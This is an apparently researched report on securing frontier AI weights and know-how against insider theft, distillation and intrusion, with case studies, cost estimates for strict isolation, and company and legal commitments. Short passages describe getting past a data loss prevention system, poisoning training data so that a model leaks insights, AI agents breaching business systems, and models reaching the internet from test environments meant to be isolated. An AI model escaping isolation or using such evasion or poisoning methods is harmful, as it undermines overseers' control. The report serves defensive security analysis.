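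Insiders can distil a model too. If a long coding session produces a 100-kilobyte transcript, ten thousand transcripts take up one gigabyte. That is a two-thousandth of the size of a two-terabyte model and a tenth of a 10-gigabyte daily limit. An employee or contractor who can use an unreleased model might therefore take out enough transcripts to be useful without requesting the weights. Zvi Mowshowitz worried most about distillation when contractors gained access to the restricted Mythos Preview. Limiting who can use a model seems to help against outsiders, as Anthropic says it hasn't seen distillation attempts against Mythos Preview or Mythos 5.

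Better defences against distillation may also make stealing the weights more attractive, because copying a model's abilities through fake accounts becomes more expensive. Anthropic's August report gives this as one reason why weight security will get harder.

### Know-how that fits in a conversation

A competitor can also steal the methods behind a model, which Brass-Gershovich and colleagues call algorithmic insights. Some, such as a training system, can run to tens of thousands of lines of code, while others take a few sentences to explain. Experts at RAND's workshop said that even an idea as important as attention, the mechanism behind today's language models, could leak through an overheard phone call or a chat at a party.

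Size therefore gives no protection, and an egress limit doesn't help. The study lists 44 ways to steal insights. Most of them come from RAND's earlier list for weights, and six are new:

- questioning staff without their realising it
- recruiting or exploiting former employees
- watching or listening from outside the building
- watching or listening from inside
- reading a screen over someone's shoulder
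- poisoning a model's training data so that it later gives insights away

The company's own AI tools are another risk, because a coding assistant with access to the whole codebase might reveal one team's methods to another.

RAND proposes five insight security levels, ISL1 to ISL5, for the same five classes of attacker as its security levels for weights. Each ISL assumes the company already protects its weights at the corresponding level.

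| Level | Examples of what it adds |
| --- | --- |
| ISL1 | Private test versions of models; better monitoring of important devices |
| ISL2 | Sharing sensitive research only with teams that need it; exit procedures for departing staff |
| ISL3 | Formal compartments with lists of who may enter; no personal devices for AI research |
| ISL4 | Encryption that separates compartments; screening of people leaving secure areas |
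| ISL5 | No remote work on protected insights; nobody works in more than one top compartment |

A company can compartmentalize knowledge much as it segments a network, so that an employee who knows one part of the training method can't give away the rest. But good research often comes from combining ideas, so the company loses some of the benefit of having its researchers in one place. Compartments also don't work retroactively, because a departing engineer still remembers how the model works after the company closes their account.

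An insight into how to build models may be more valuable than the weights of any single model, because it can be used in every later one. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues give the example of training on human feedback, which makes language models much more useful and better behaved. Someone who stole the method early wouldn't have had a working model, but with enough computing power, data and engineers, they could have improved every model they trained afterwards. A group that wants to use a model now would therefore gain more from stealing weights, while a company or country that already builds its own models would gain more from stealing insights.

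### Do stolen weights go stale?

One could argue that a developer only needs to protect each model for a few months, because AI improves quickly. By the time a thief had put the stolen copy to use, the developer would have a better model and competitors would have caught up.

The money a thief saves by stealing a model shrinks as the computing power needed to match it falls. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues cite research on language models from 2012 to 2023 that found the computing power needed to reach a given level of performance halved about every eight months. At that rate, if a model took $100 million of computing to train, a competitor could match it for about $50 million eight months later and $12.5 million after two years. If progress is faster now, the savings from theft shrink sooner.

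Slow thefts are less worthwhile because weights lose value over time. If they lose half their value every eight months, a thief who takes 100 days to steal them gets about 75% of their original value, but one who takes 530 days gets only 22%. The loss of value also reduces the danger from someone who stores an encrypted copy and hopes to break the encryption in ten years. An egress limit that can't prevent a theft might still delay it until the model has little commercial value.

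An older model can evidently still be worth having, although distillers seem to prefer new ones. According to Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks*, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to a new Claude model within 24 hours of its release. The rest of the traffic didn't move, however, and Zhipu later chose an older model because it was easier to copy.

The calculation also measures only what it would cost to replace the model. A model remains just as able to help someone make a biological weapon after a better model exists, but stealing it makes less difference once people can get the same help from an unguarded model. If distilled models reach that level within months, protecting the original for longer will prevent little misuse. If the developer is well ahead in a dangerous area, or its competitors guard their models, the protection might need to last for years.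 Hacking ability may become less dangerous sooner, because software companies can use the time to fix the flaws that the model would find.

A thief can also use a stolen model to build the next one. According to Anthropic, Alibaba used Claude for distillation and also for help with its internal infrastructure, training environments and research on new architectures. A company with stolen weights could do the same without paying for access or risking a ban, and it would keep any progress it made even after the weights were out of date.

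Even if each model needed protection for only eight months, the developer would always have a newer one to protect. An employee who finds a way to take the current model can wait and take the next one. The main benefit of models becoming outdated is that the developer can spend less on guarding old ones, once it has checked what harm a thief could do with them.

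## What have real thefts, leaks and break-ins shown?

In each of the two best-known leaks of language-model weights, the developer had given copies to approved outsiders and someone then put a copy on the internet, so no break-in was needed.

### Leaks through approved recipients

Meta announced LLaMA, a family of four language models, in February 2023. It gave the weights to researchers who applied for them and accepted non-commercial terms. The Verge reported that March that a download link had appeared on the forum 4chan about a week after the announcement. Meta asked websites to take copies down, but within days hobbyists were running the smallest version on laptops. Meta never publicly named the person responsible.

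The French developer Mistral had a similar leak in January 2024, when an anonymous user posted a model called "miqu" on Hugging Face. People who tried it thought it behaved like Mistral's models. Mistral's chief executive, Arthur Mensch, soon confirmed on X that an "over-enthusiastic employee" of an early customer had leaked a compressed, watermarked copy of an old model. Mensch didn't say whether the watermark had helped identify the customer.

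Segmenting Meta's or Mistral's network could not have prevented either leak, because the copies were already on other people's machines, protected only by the recipients' promises. A developer that installs its model on another organisation's premises takes the same kind of risk, unless the hardware there keeps the weights hidden.

Neither case is good evidence of what happens to a company that guards its weights closely. Mensch said Mistral had distributed the model "quite openly", and Meta published the next version of LLaMA for almost anyone to download.

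At least one earlier leak started with a break-in. In October 2022 NovelAI, a small company that sells AI-generated stories and pictures, announced that intruders had got into its code repositories. Files that then spread online included the weights of its image models. NovelAI had far less to spend on security than a frontier developer, but the case shows that weights can also leak through people without permission to access them.

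### The Google engineer

The best-documented theft by an employee is the one by Linwei Ding, a Google software engineer, because it went to trial. According to the Department of Justice's *Superseding Indictment* (2025), Google hired Ding in 2019 to work on the software that runs its AI data centres. Google restricted the documents he later took to employees whose duties related to them. Ding was one of those employees, so the restriction didn't stop him.

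From May 2022 to May 2023, Ding uploaded more than 1,000 confidential files to a personal account. Google had a data loss prevention system, which monitors transfers for signs of confidential material leaving. When the Department of Justice announced the first charges in March 2024 (*Chinese National Residing in California Arrested for Theft*), prosecutors alleged that Ding got past the system by copying text into a note-taking program and uploading the notes as PDFs.

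A cap on outgoing data would not have helped much either. The Wire China reported that prosecutors counted more than 14,000 pages. At 3 kilobytes a page, that is about 42 megabytes of text, or roughly 1/48,000 the size of a two-terabyte model. The PDFs were probably larger than plain text, but still tiny compared with a model, and he spread the uploads over almost a year.

Google first caught Ding in December 2023, when he uploaded more files to a second personal account while in China. He told an investigator that he wanted a record of his own work, and on 8 December he signed a statement that he had deleted every copy. Google suspended his access and searched his network history only after it learned, three weeks later, that he had pitched a Chinese start-up to investors in Beijing as its chief executive. The search revealed the earlier uploads, the oldest of which were 19 months old.

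The signed statement did little good. According to the Department of Justice's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty Of Economic Espionage*, Ding downloaded the stolen files to his own computer less than two weeks before he resigned. He resigned on 26 December, so the download came after the statement. A search of his history on 8 December might have exposed the whole theft before that download.

Google's investigators also found security footage of another employee scanning Ding's badge at the office on three days when Ding was in China. The employee told them that Ding had asked for this to hide his travels. The employee may not have known about the theft, but a thief who can get this sort of favour might also get a colleague to approve a request carelessly under a two-person rule.

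A jury convicted Ding in January 2026 on seven counts of stealing trade secrets and seven of economic espionage. In August the judge, Vince Chhabria, threw out the espionage counts. Reuters' *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* (2026) reports that Chhabria found too little evidence that Ding knew or intended that his conduct would benefit the Chinese government. In the ruling, quoted in MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding acquitted of economic espionage by US judge* (2026), Chhabria also found no sign that Ding meant to give the secrets to anyone in that government.

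Ding's theft convictions stand for now. On 1 September, Chhabria sentenced him to one day less than a year in prison (Miller, 2026, *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets*). By October, Ding was appealing and the State Department had sanctioned his business network (MLex, *Former Google engineer Ding’s company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*).

The stolen documents described chips, machines and the software that connects them. The verdict didn't concern weights, so the case is better evidence about detection than about weight theft. Law360's *Ex-Google Engineer Wins Partial Acquittal After IP Theft Trial* quotes Chhabria calling the theft "ad hoc, disorganized and feeble", yet Google took more than a year and a half to notice it.

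### Accusations at xAI and OpenAI

Elon Musk's AI company, xAI, accused a former engineer of something similar, though over days instead of months. Its *Complaint* (2025) accuses Xuechen Li of stealing trade secrets, breaking a confidentiality agreement, committing fraud and accessing data unlawfully. Li joined in February 2024 as one of the first 20 or so engineers and helped train the company's Grok models, according to Bloomberg Government's *X.AI Researcher Stole Trade Secrets to Take To OpenAI, Suit Says*.

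According to xAI, Li copied confidential material to his own devices on 25 July 2025, the day he sold a second batch of company shares. He had already accepted a job at OpenAI. The Deep Dive's *xAI Seeks Emergency Order to Block Ex-Employee From Starting at OpenAI* reports that xAI's security monitoring detected the copying on 11 August, 17 days later, when Li had already left. PPC Land's *xAI sues former engineer for allegedly stealing ChatGPT beating technology* reports that, according to the complaint, during meetings at a law firm Li admitted in a handwritten document that he had taken the material.

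These are one side's allegations in a civil suit. If they are accurate, xAI's controls recorded the copying but didn't block it, and nobody acted on that record until the engineer had left. Reports of the suit mention trade secrets and confidential information, but not weights.

xAI had less success when it sued OpenAI itself for poaching staff and encouraging them to steal. A federal judge dismissed that suit for the second time in June 2026 and didn't allow xAI to amend it again. As Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Again Defeats X.AI Trade Secrets Suit Over Code, Ex-Staff* (2026) explains, the judge ruled that asking a new hire about past work isn't the same as encouraging theft. A company can therefore lose know-how in a job interview without any theft that a court would recognise.

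*How OpenAI Used AI to Detect Insider Threats* (Cross, 2026) reports that a routine sweep on 30 September 2026 found a thumb-sized recorder in an OpenAI executive conference room, and that OpenAI used its own models to analyse the data on it. Federal agents arrested an OpenAI engineer on 9 October. The engineer has pleaded not guilty, according to a November report by the Chinese news site Ifeng. TechSpot reported in October that OpenAI saw no sign that anyone had accessed its weights.

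AsiaOne's *OpenAI employees warned about operational security lapses for years, sources say* (2026) describes a court filing in which prosecutors allege that the engineer used an AI tool for employees to find out which executives were visiting Saudi Arabia and who was likely to meet Saudi ministers. He was also in contact with a Saudi royal who wanted to recruit him for a new AI venture.

Network boundaries can't stop a microphone in a meeting room from picking up plans and know-how. Segmentation is more relevant to the alleged use of the AI tool. An assistant that can search all of a company's documents lets each employee quickly find information that used to be scattered, unless it applies the documents' own access rules.

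Former colleagues told reporters that they weren't surprised by the recorder. Five people told Reuters, in an article carried by AsiaOne, that staff had warned OpenAI's leaders and board about lax security since before ChatGPT's release in late 2022. OpenAI kept most of its code in a single repository, where anyone with access could see the details of many projects unrelated to their own work. It also kept much of its research documentation on GitHub and Slack. The repository's size and complexity may once have discouraged thieves, but an AI agent can now search it for them.

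OpenAI answered that it invests heavily in security, keeps much of its most sensitive work in separate repositories with strict access controls, and doesn't store the weights in the shared repository. Both accounts could be true if OpenAI separated the weights fairly early but left much of its know-how open to most engineers. The sources are anonymous, and some may have left the company on bad terms. But one said that in August 2026 OpenAI moved a quarter of its production engineers to security infrastructure, which suggests that management also thought a lot needed fixing.

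### Contractors and a supplier's software

Vendors' contractors obtained a key to Anthropic's models in April 2026, and Anthropic learned of it only through an outside tip, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026). The contractors' access had lasted several weeks, and for about two of those weeks it included Mythos Preview without the filters that normally block help with biological weapons.

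Anthropic wrote in its August 2026 risk report that, before April, a malicious person with no hacking skill could probably have got unfiltered access to some of its models by getting a job at one of its vendors.

The contractors took no weights, partly because of segmentation. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* notes that their access ran through the vendors' environment, which is separate from the service that ordinary customers use. Their key also only let them send prompts, so to reach the weights they would have had to find another flaw in the systems behind that interface. But they apparently just wanted to use models outside their assigned work, so the incident doesn't show how far a contractor who was after the weights would have got.

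An intrusion into Anthropic's business systems became public in October 2026. Researchers at Cathedral, a security start-up, said their AI agents had got in through third-party software in under 12 hours and had reached salary records and internal messages. *AI Agents Breached Anthropic's Business Systems*, published by eSecurity Planet, reported that Anthropic confirmed a limited intrusion that exposed some customers' contact and account details. Anthropic said the agents hadn't reached weights, source code or conversations with its models.

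The companies disagree about how serious this was. Anthropic said Cathedral overstated the risk and broke the rules of its bug-bounty programme, which rewards outsiders for reporting flaws. Cathedral said it had followed research standards.

Segmentation plausibly limited the damage. Anthropic's network is segmented, and a company's payroll software has no reason to connect to the machines that hold its models. But this counts as a test of the boundary only if the agents tried to cross it and failed, and Anthropic's statement that they didn't reach the weights doesn't show whether they tried.

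A breach that reaches only a company's business systems can still help someone steal the weights. Internal messages may show who works on the systems that store the weights, and salary records could suggest which of those employees would be open to a bribe. The thief could then try to bribe one of them to copy the weights instead of crossing the network boundary.

A boundary can also be missing, as in summer 2026, when models reached the internet from test environments that were supposed to be isolated. Anthropic admitted that it had largely relied on one layer of defence, the configuration of the environment.

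### The stolen Microsoft key

The most instructive cloud case is a 2023 email break-in that did not involve AI models. Hackers whom Microsoft links to China and calls Storm-0558 read the email of more than 500 people at 22 organisations, including senior American officials. They had obtained one of Microsoft's signing keys, which let them forge the digital tokens that an email server accepts as proof that a user has already logged in.

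*Review of the Summer 2023 Microsoft Exchange Online Intrusion*, published by the US government's Cyber Safety Review Board in 2024, found that Microsoft had created the key the attackers used in 2016 and should have retired it well before the attack. The key was meant only for consumer accounts, but a flaw in Microsoft's software let it work for business and government accounts too. The Board called the intrusion preventable and Microsoft's security culture inadequate, and found that other large cloud companies had controls that Microsoft lacked.

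The State Department discovered the intrusion using detailed logs for which it paid extra, and then told Microsoft. Many other customers didn't have those logs. Microsoft first suggested that the hackers had found the key in a crash report, but later acknowledged that it had never found a crash report containing the key. By the time of the Board's review, Microsoft still didn't know how or when the hackers had obtained the key.

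The customers' own network boundaries made no difference, because the forged tokens looked genuine. A developer that stores weights in a rented cloud often relies on the cloud company's login system in the same way. If a thief could forge a login for one of the developer's engineers, the policy engine would treat the thief as authorised. Confidential computing would help only if the thief couldn't also use the forged login to change the rules for releasing the decryption key.

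The Storm-0558 case shows that a large cloud company can lose one of its most important secrets and be unable to work out how. If a developer asks its cloud company whether anyone has copied the weights, the company could honestly say no and be wrong. Storm-0558 consisted of outsiders, so the case doesn't show whether a cloud company's own staff would take a customer's weights, and no cloud employee did so in any of the cases described here.

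### Who noticed, and how late

The cases differ widely in how they came to light.

| Case | Access | Boundary | What they took | How it came to light |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| NovelAI, 2022 | Intruders in the code repositories | Failed | Code and image-model weights | Company announced a breach; files spread online |
| LLaMA, 2023 | Approved researchers held the files | None after delivery | Weights | Link on a public forum |
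| Microsoft, 2023 | Hackers with a signing key | Failed, because of a software flaw | Email | A customer's logs |
| Mistral's miqu, 2024 | Customer's employee held the file | None after delivery | Compressed weights | Public upload |
| Ding at Google, 2022–23 | Job gave access to the documents | Let him in; monitoring missed the first year | Chip and data-centre secrets | Later uploads, then news of his start-up |
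| Li at xAI, 2025 (alleged) | Engineer training the models | Didn't block the copying | Trade secrets | Security review after he left |
| Contractors at Anthropic's vendors, 2026 | Key to the models | Vendor platform failed; weights stayed out of reach | Use of the models | Outside tip |
| OpenAI engineer, 2026 (alleged; denies it) | Employee in the building | Failed to keep a recorder out of the room | Not public | Routine sweep |
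| Cathedral at Anthropic, 2026 | Intruders using third-party software | Business systems failed; weights stayed out of reach | Salary records, messages, customer details | Cathedral's public account |

The victims' own security checks found Ding's last uploads, Li's alleged copying and the recorder at OpenAI. In the first two cases, confidential files had already left the company. The LLaMA and miqu leaks were discovered only because someone published the models. Outsiders had to tell Microsoft about the stolen key and Anthropic about the contractors.

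Egress limits only slow a theft down, and some of these companies needed a long time to notice a problem. Suppose a developer caps outgoing data at 10 gigabytes a day and a thief can use all of it. In the 17 days that xAI says it took to notice Li, the thief could take 170 gigabytes. That is less than a tenth of a two-terabyte model, but more than the whole model after 14-fold compression, which would shrink it to about 143 gigabytes. In the 19 months before Google found Ding's first uploads, the thief could take nearly three uncompressed copies. A theft of weights would produce more unusual traffic than Ding's PDFs did, so a good monitoring system should notice it sooner.

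### What the public record leaves out

A theft that nobody detects doesn't lead to a lawsuit or a trial. The known cases therefore overrepresent careless thieves, such as an engineer who advertised his plans to investors, and people who wanted an audience, such as whoever posted LLaMA. An intelligence service that obtained a model would have strong reason to keep quiet and run it on its own machines. The lack of a prosecution for stealing frontier weights would be reassuring only if such thefts were usually discovered.

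A few years without a known theft prove little about the risk. If each of five developers had an 18% chance every year of a known theft of weights by staff, there would still be about a 1-in-20 chance of finding none over three years (0.82¹⁵ ≈ 0.05). If only half of all thefts come to light, the true risk could be as high as 36% a year with the same record. These percentages are upper limits, not estimates, and the real risk may be far lower.

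Companies also decide what to tell the public. *The New York Times* reported in July 2024 that a hacker had got into OpenAI's internal messaging system early in 2023 and taken details about its technology. OpenAI had told its employees and board in April 2023 but didn't announce the break-in publicly, partly because the hacker had taken no information about customers.

Sometimes the company itself doesn't know what happened. The switch that turned off Anthropic's biological filters for its contractors also turned off the record of what those filters would have flagged, and nobody noticed for 11 months. The Next Web reports that Anthropic's first risk report, in February 2026, didn't consider the contractors' platforms as a source of risk, and that the company now thinks other such gaps are more likely. Anthropic could still go back through the conversations it had kept, but Microsoft no longer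 had the logs that might have shown how its key was stolen.

The public record is also missing the cases where segmentation worked. If a gateway blocks an engineer from opening a model outside their job, the company may deal with it privately or treat it as a mistake. Developers rarely publish such incidents, and they have good reason not to describe the boundary that worked. Without reports of blocked attempts, outsiders can't compare how often segmentation stops an insider with how often it fails.

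## What does strict isolation cost, and who has adopted it?

No developer has published how much money or research time it would lose by adopting strict isolation. The SL5 draft contains no prices, but its requirements are specific enough for some rough estimates.

### Waiting for review

Thiergart and colleagues let only tested and signed code run inside a weight enclave. Suppose a researcher tries ten versions of a program, each depending on the result of the last and taking 15 minutes to write and run. In a live session, the work takes 2.5 hours. If testing, review and signing add four hours to every version, it takes 42.5 hours, more than a working week.

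The researcher can avoid most of the delay by writing one program with adjustable settings. A single review then covers all ten trials, and the total falls to 6.5 hours. But a program with many settings is harder to check, because a dishonest researcher could choose a combination that the reviewer never considered.

Reviewing also takes staff time. If 100 researchers each submit five changes a day and each change takes 20 minutes to read, the company needs about 167 hours of reviewing a day, or 21 full-time reviewers. AI reviewers could do much of this work, but they have the weaknesses discussed earlier.

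Strict isolation mostly burdens people who need the weights for fine-tuning, interpretability research or training, because code that runs outside the enclave doesn't always need a full human review beforehand. A team that tests its ideas on small models might hardly notice the enclave until it wants to try them on the best model.

Limiting what each employee knows could reduce productivity more than reviewing code would. Thiergart said in 2025 that the extreme compartmentalisation typical of American insider programmes would have "prohibitive productivity costs" for AI companies. Her claim is more credible than a company's would be because she advocates much stronger security, but she gave no figure.

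### Offices without windows

Every machine on the SL5 Network, including those on researchers' desks, has to be in what Thiergart and colleagues call a Red Zone, a room that follows the US government's construction standards for handling secret intelligence. It has soundproofed walls, interlocking doors and normally no windows. Staff may not bring in wireless devices, cameras, microphones or video-conferencing equipment, so a researcher couldn't join a video call from their desk.

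The most expensive part of strict isolation could be the rule that anyone without the highest clearance needs an escort. Taken literally, the rule means a company with 500 researchers on the network must either clear nearly all of them to the level designed for custodians of the weights or pay for escorts. At one escort for every ten researchers, the company would need 50 escorts.

Keeping two authorised people in a zone around the clock takes another 336 working hours a week, or more than eight full-time jobs, before allowing for holidays and sickness.

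Thiergart said that moving frontier engineers to the desert, next to the data centres, would be extremely hard because none of them want to go. The draft therefore allows Red Zones in cities such as San Francisco, with encrypted links to the data centres. She also said that US security clearances take too long for the AI industry, and that a very high proportion of its technical staff are not US citizens. A company that required clearances would therefore lose many of its researchers.

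### One model in one building

Training changes a model's weights in many small steps. When several sites train the same model, they exchange their proposed corrections, called gradients, after each step. The gradients take up roughly as much space as the weights. If a two-terabyte model takes one step every ten seconds, each site must send about 17 petabytes a day (2 terabytes × 8,640 steps). With an egress limit of 10 gigabytes a day, a single exchange would take 200 days.

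Larger transfers would have to go on encrypted drives. A courier who carries two terabytes a day moves data at a respectable average of 185 megabits per second, but the wait between deliveries is too long for ordinary training, which needs an exchange every few seconds. Thiergart and colleagues suggest, as a speculative example, a form of reinforcement learning in which the sites exchange gradients once a day.

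Researchers have found ways for machines that train a model together to exchange data less often. In DiLoCo, a method that Google DeepMind published in 2023, groups of machines took about 500 training steps between exchanges, though the models were far smaller than today's. If each step took ten seconds, the groups would still need to exchange data about 17 times a day.

A developer that followed the draft would probably have to train its best model at one site. If it had spread its accelerators evenly over five sites, a training run could use only a fifth of them. To avoid that limit, it would need a single site with enough power and cooling for the whole run.

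Thiergart and colleagues don't know whether any long-distance connection between enclaves could withstand a capable state. For ordinary links between Red Zones, they require two encryption devices in series, from different manufacturers, so that a flaw in one doesn't expose the traffic. If either device fails, the link should stop. If each device works 99.9% of the time, the link would be down about 17.5 hours a year, compared with 8.8 for a single device. The draft leaves open how to provide backup.

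### Customers in several clouds

In 2025 Thiergart listed it as an open question whether inference could continue at all at SL5. The 2026 draft avoids the problem by leaving out service to the public, on the assumption that a lab's best model will become worth more for research than for sales.

This may be right eventually, but it is a risky choice for a company that depends on customers now. Anthropic sells Claude through three clouds, and its shares began trading in November 2026. To serve the same customers from enclaves, it would need guarded rooms in each cloud company's data centres. The two-person rule alone requires more than eight jobs per site, so 30 sites would need about 250 highly vetted people. With fewer sites, answers would travel further and some customers could lose the option of keeping their data in their own country.

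A developer could instead isolate only its strongest model and sell weaker ones as usual. It would give up the income from its strongest model for as long as that model stayed isolated.

### Ordering years ahead

A developer can change a network rule in an afternoon, but it has to request a chip's security features years before delivery. Shielded buildings and staff with the right clearances also take a long time to arrange.

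The task force therefore wants developers to start on the slow parts now and decide later whether to isolate. Under its timetable, labs would be ready by 2028 or 2029 and able to activate SL5 within six months. A developer would pay early for rooms and chips that it may never use at that level, but it wouldn't have to wait years if the need became urgent.

The timetable looks tight. In May 2025 Thiergart hoped to give American labs this option within three years, ideally sooner, and said the effort was probably already about three years late. The current target falls at or after the end of that period. Six months is also a long time to spend activating the option when the leading companies are only a few months apart.

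Several open questions could change the cost considerably. Besides those about private vetting, suitable chips and the size of the egress limit, Thiergart and colleagues ask:

- whether separate Red Zones can share power, cooling and fire-suppression systems
- whether racks need the full shielding against stray signals or a reduced version
- how to screen staff who aren't US citizens, and staff in offices abroad, to an equivalent standard
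- whether employers can carry out the monitoring in states with strict privacy laws, such as California and Illinois
- whether a company can meaningfully certify its own facilities

The question about California matters most in practice because Anthropic and OpenAI are both headquartered there. On the last question, the draft lets the company's chief security officer or site security manager approve a Red Zone, whereas a government agency approves real intelligence facilities. An officer who reports to the chief executive may find it hard to close a building that cost hundreds of millions of dollars.

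### Anthropic's prototype

Anthropic is the only developer known to have publicly reported an attempt at something similar. The report is in its Frontier Safety Roadmap, a list of public goals that it grades itself on. One "moonshot" project was to build a mock research environment under extreme security.

In May 2026, Anthropic postponed the first phase from 15 May to 30 September so that staff could work on ordinary security improvements. It also wrote that early discussions had left it sceptical that isolated networks were feasible within one to two years, when it thought powerful AI might arrive.

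By 19 October, Anthropic had a prototype of its main workflows and infrastructure, and had studied the systems that would take longest to change. It spent most of the effort running real kinds of work in isolated environments to measure the loss of productivity. It didn't build matching physical security, so the prototype is far from SL5. Anthropic has begun adding some of the controls it identified to its working systems, and plans to run some inference in isolation "in the near future". It hasn't published the productivity loss it measured, or said which models it will run in isolation or for which customers.

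The October report is more encouraging than the May report, but the two are consistent. Inference is the easiest work to isolate, because only short texts have to cross the boundary, and Anthropic already serves some government customers from clouds built for secret work. Isolating research is harder for the reasons above, and Anthropic hasn't said it plans to do so.

Strict isolation may also come too late. Anthropic thinks AI could plausibly automate the work of large research teams as soon as early 2027, which is the situation the SL5 draft is meant for. If both forecasts are right, a model this capable could exist a year or two before anyone can isolate it.

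In the meantime, Anthropic relies on less drastic measures. By 1 January 2027 it wants central records of all its critical AI development, with AI searching them for suspicious behaviour by people or models. By 1 July 2027 it aims to complete a strong majority of a long list of security improvements. Monitoring disrupts research much less than an enclave does, but it can only catch a thief who leaves a recognisable trace. Anthropic removes sensitive details from its public roadmap but gives the full version to all full-time employees. This helps staff hold the company to its goals, but it also lets most insiders read the sensitive details.

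In October Anthropic added goals for physical security in data centres and for the security of the underlying machines, because it is building its own data centres and running more machines without a cloud company's software underneath. Owning the building means the cloud operator can no longer copy the weights, but Anthropic then has to hire, vet and supervise the technicians itself, which it has little experience doing.

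### What the companies promise

In February 2026 Anthropic rewrote its Responsible Scaling Policy, including its promises about future security. Under the current version, from July, Anthropic recommends security roughly in line with RAND's SL4 at two thresholds. The first is a model that could replace the scarce experts needed to develop new chemical or biological weapons. The second is a model that could automate AI research, which Anthropic defines as replacing all its research staff at up to five times the cost, or doubling the pace of AI progress.

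These are recommendations for the whole industry. Anthropic itself promises to maintain or improve its existing ASL-3 protections, which don't cover insiders with access to the systems that process weights. It also promises to pursue the roadmap's goals, which aren't binding. Some further commitments apply only if it can be confident that competitors are doing the same.

Anthropic's reason is that the danger depends on what every developer does. If one paused to improve its security while the others continued, the least careful developers would set the pace, and the developer that paused would lose its influence and its ability to do safety research at the frontier.

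In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, their March assessment of the change, Williams and Freund of the AI governance think tank GovAI write that Anthropic used to start from a high standard and could lower it if competitors didn't match it. It now starts from a lower standard and will raise it if others do, or if it has a clear lead. Anthropic also dropped its implied promise to pause if it couldn't keep the risks acceptable.

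They reacted rather negatively at first, worrying that other companies would use the change as an excuse to weaken their own commitments. They came to see it more favourably because Anthropic hadn't lowered any existing protection, and because they preferred honesty about constraints to a promise the company wouldn't keep. The old promise also gave Anthropic a reason not to admit that a model had reached a threshold, since admitting it would trigger expensive security work. They still thought Anthropic could have promised more, such as a minimum number of staff for its security goals.

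Google DeepMind takes a similar position in the September 2025 version of its Frontier Safety Framework. It recommends about SL2 for models that could give serious help with weapons or hacking, SL3 for models that greatly accelerate AI research, and SL4 for models that automate it. It says that one company's security measures benefit society much less if the rest of the field doesn't adopt them.

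The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework lists types of security controls instead of RAND levels. For models with "High" capability, these include zero trust, network segmentation, restricted access and regular outside audits. For the next category, "Critical", OpenAI says it will halt development until it has specified adequate safeguards and security controls. As written, this is the firmest of the three promises, but OpenAI decides both when a model is Critical and what counts as adequate.

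None of the three companies has promised SL5. Williams and Freund report that Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewriting of Anthropic's policy, thinks SL5 isn't currently possible for anyone.

Anthropic did delay a model nine months after dropping the implied promise to pause. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes the announcement of 30 November, in which Amodei says the company wanted a higher standard of security and alignment than it had at the time. It therefore moved the start of training from November to January. No incident had prompted the decision.

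*Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Anthropic is also transferring more than 100 people, including several senior leaders, from the teams that build its models to alignment, security, monitoring and safeguards, where it had already moved dozens of technical staff. This is the best available figure for what a developer is willing to commit, although the public can't tell how many of these people will work on protecting the weights. Investors didn't seem to mind, as the shares rose about 7% when the market opened.

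### What the law requires

European and US rules mostly require developers to have and follow a security plan. None requires an enclave or sets a RAND security level.

| Rule | Theft of weights and insiders | Who checks |
| --- | --- | --- |
| EU Code of Practice | Security goal must cover insiders; detailed measures for unreleased weights | The European Commission's AI Office |
| California's SB 53 | Published plan must cover transfer of weights by "internal or external parties" | State attorney general; emergency office receives reports |
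| New York's RAISE Act | Similar to California's after amendment | New office in the state's financial regulator |
| White House accord, September 2026 | Voluntary internal controls and audits | Mainly the companies |

The EU Code of Practice is the most detailed. It is voluntary, but developers can use it to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act, which requires adequate cybersecurity for the most capable models and the buildings that house them. A developer that signs the safety chapter must name the attackers it intends to stop, including insiders. Besides running background checks, it must keep a register of every place that stores unreleased weights, encrypt those weights, and raise an alarm if someone copies them to an unmanaged device. If it finds that someone has stolen the weights, it must send the AI Office a first report within five days.

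Under the AI Act, the Commission can enforce these duties from August 2026, with fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The developer still chooses its own security goal, so an inspector would mainly judge whether the goal is reasonable and whether the measures meet it.

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, applies its main duties to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. They have to publish and follow a framework that covers, among other things, how they protect unreleased weights from theft or tampering by insiders and outsiders. The attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million for each violation. The law doesn't set a minimum level of protection or require an independent audit.

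SB 53 also has a gap in its reporting rules. A theft of weights counts as a "critical safety incident" only if it results in death or injury. If an employee quietly sold a model to a foreign government and nobody had yet been harmed, the developer wouldn't have to report it under that definition.

New York's RAISE Act was originally broader than California's law. The legislature's bill required developers to report the theft of weights if the theft gave evidence of an increased risk of serious harm. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the bill in December 2025 after agreeing with legislators on amendments that brought it close to California's law. Developers will have 72 hours to report an incident, and the law is due to take effect in January 2027.

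The federal government has chosen to work with AI companies over regulating them, a preference the vice president praised on 29 September 2026, according to *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* (Robles, 2026). *Trump releases AI accord with tech executives, formally introduces 'super intelligence'* (The News International, 2026) describes the executive order as renaming AI across federal agencies, which wouldn't by itself oblige a developer to protect anything.

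The accord that accompanied the order is more relevant. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that six AI companies agreed to terms on internal controls, audits and board oversight. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), Anthropic's chief executive says the accord also advocated steps similar to the embedded evaluators his company has accepted. An auditor or evaluator with that kind of access could check whether a developer's segmentation works as described. But the accord is voluntary, and *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) sums up part of its message as "police yourselves".

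Companies mostly check their own compliance. Williams and Freund point out that Anthropic sets its own goals, judges its own progress and decides what to redact. An outside party reviews each year whether Anthropic has followed its main procedures, which is different from testing whether an engineer could steal a model. A regulator could require that test and see the result in confidence, since publishing it would help thieves.

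### Would isolation cost a lab its lead?

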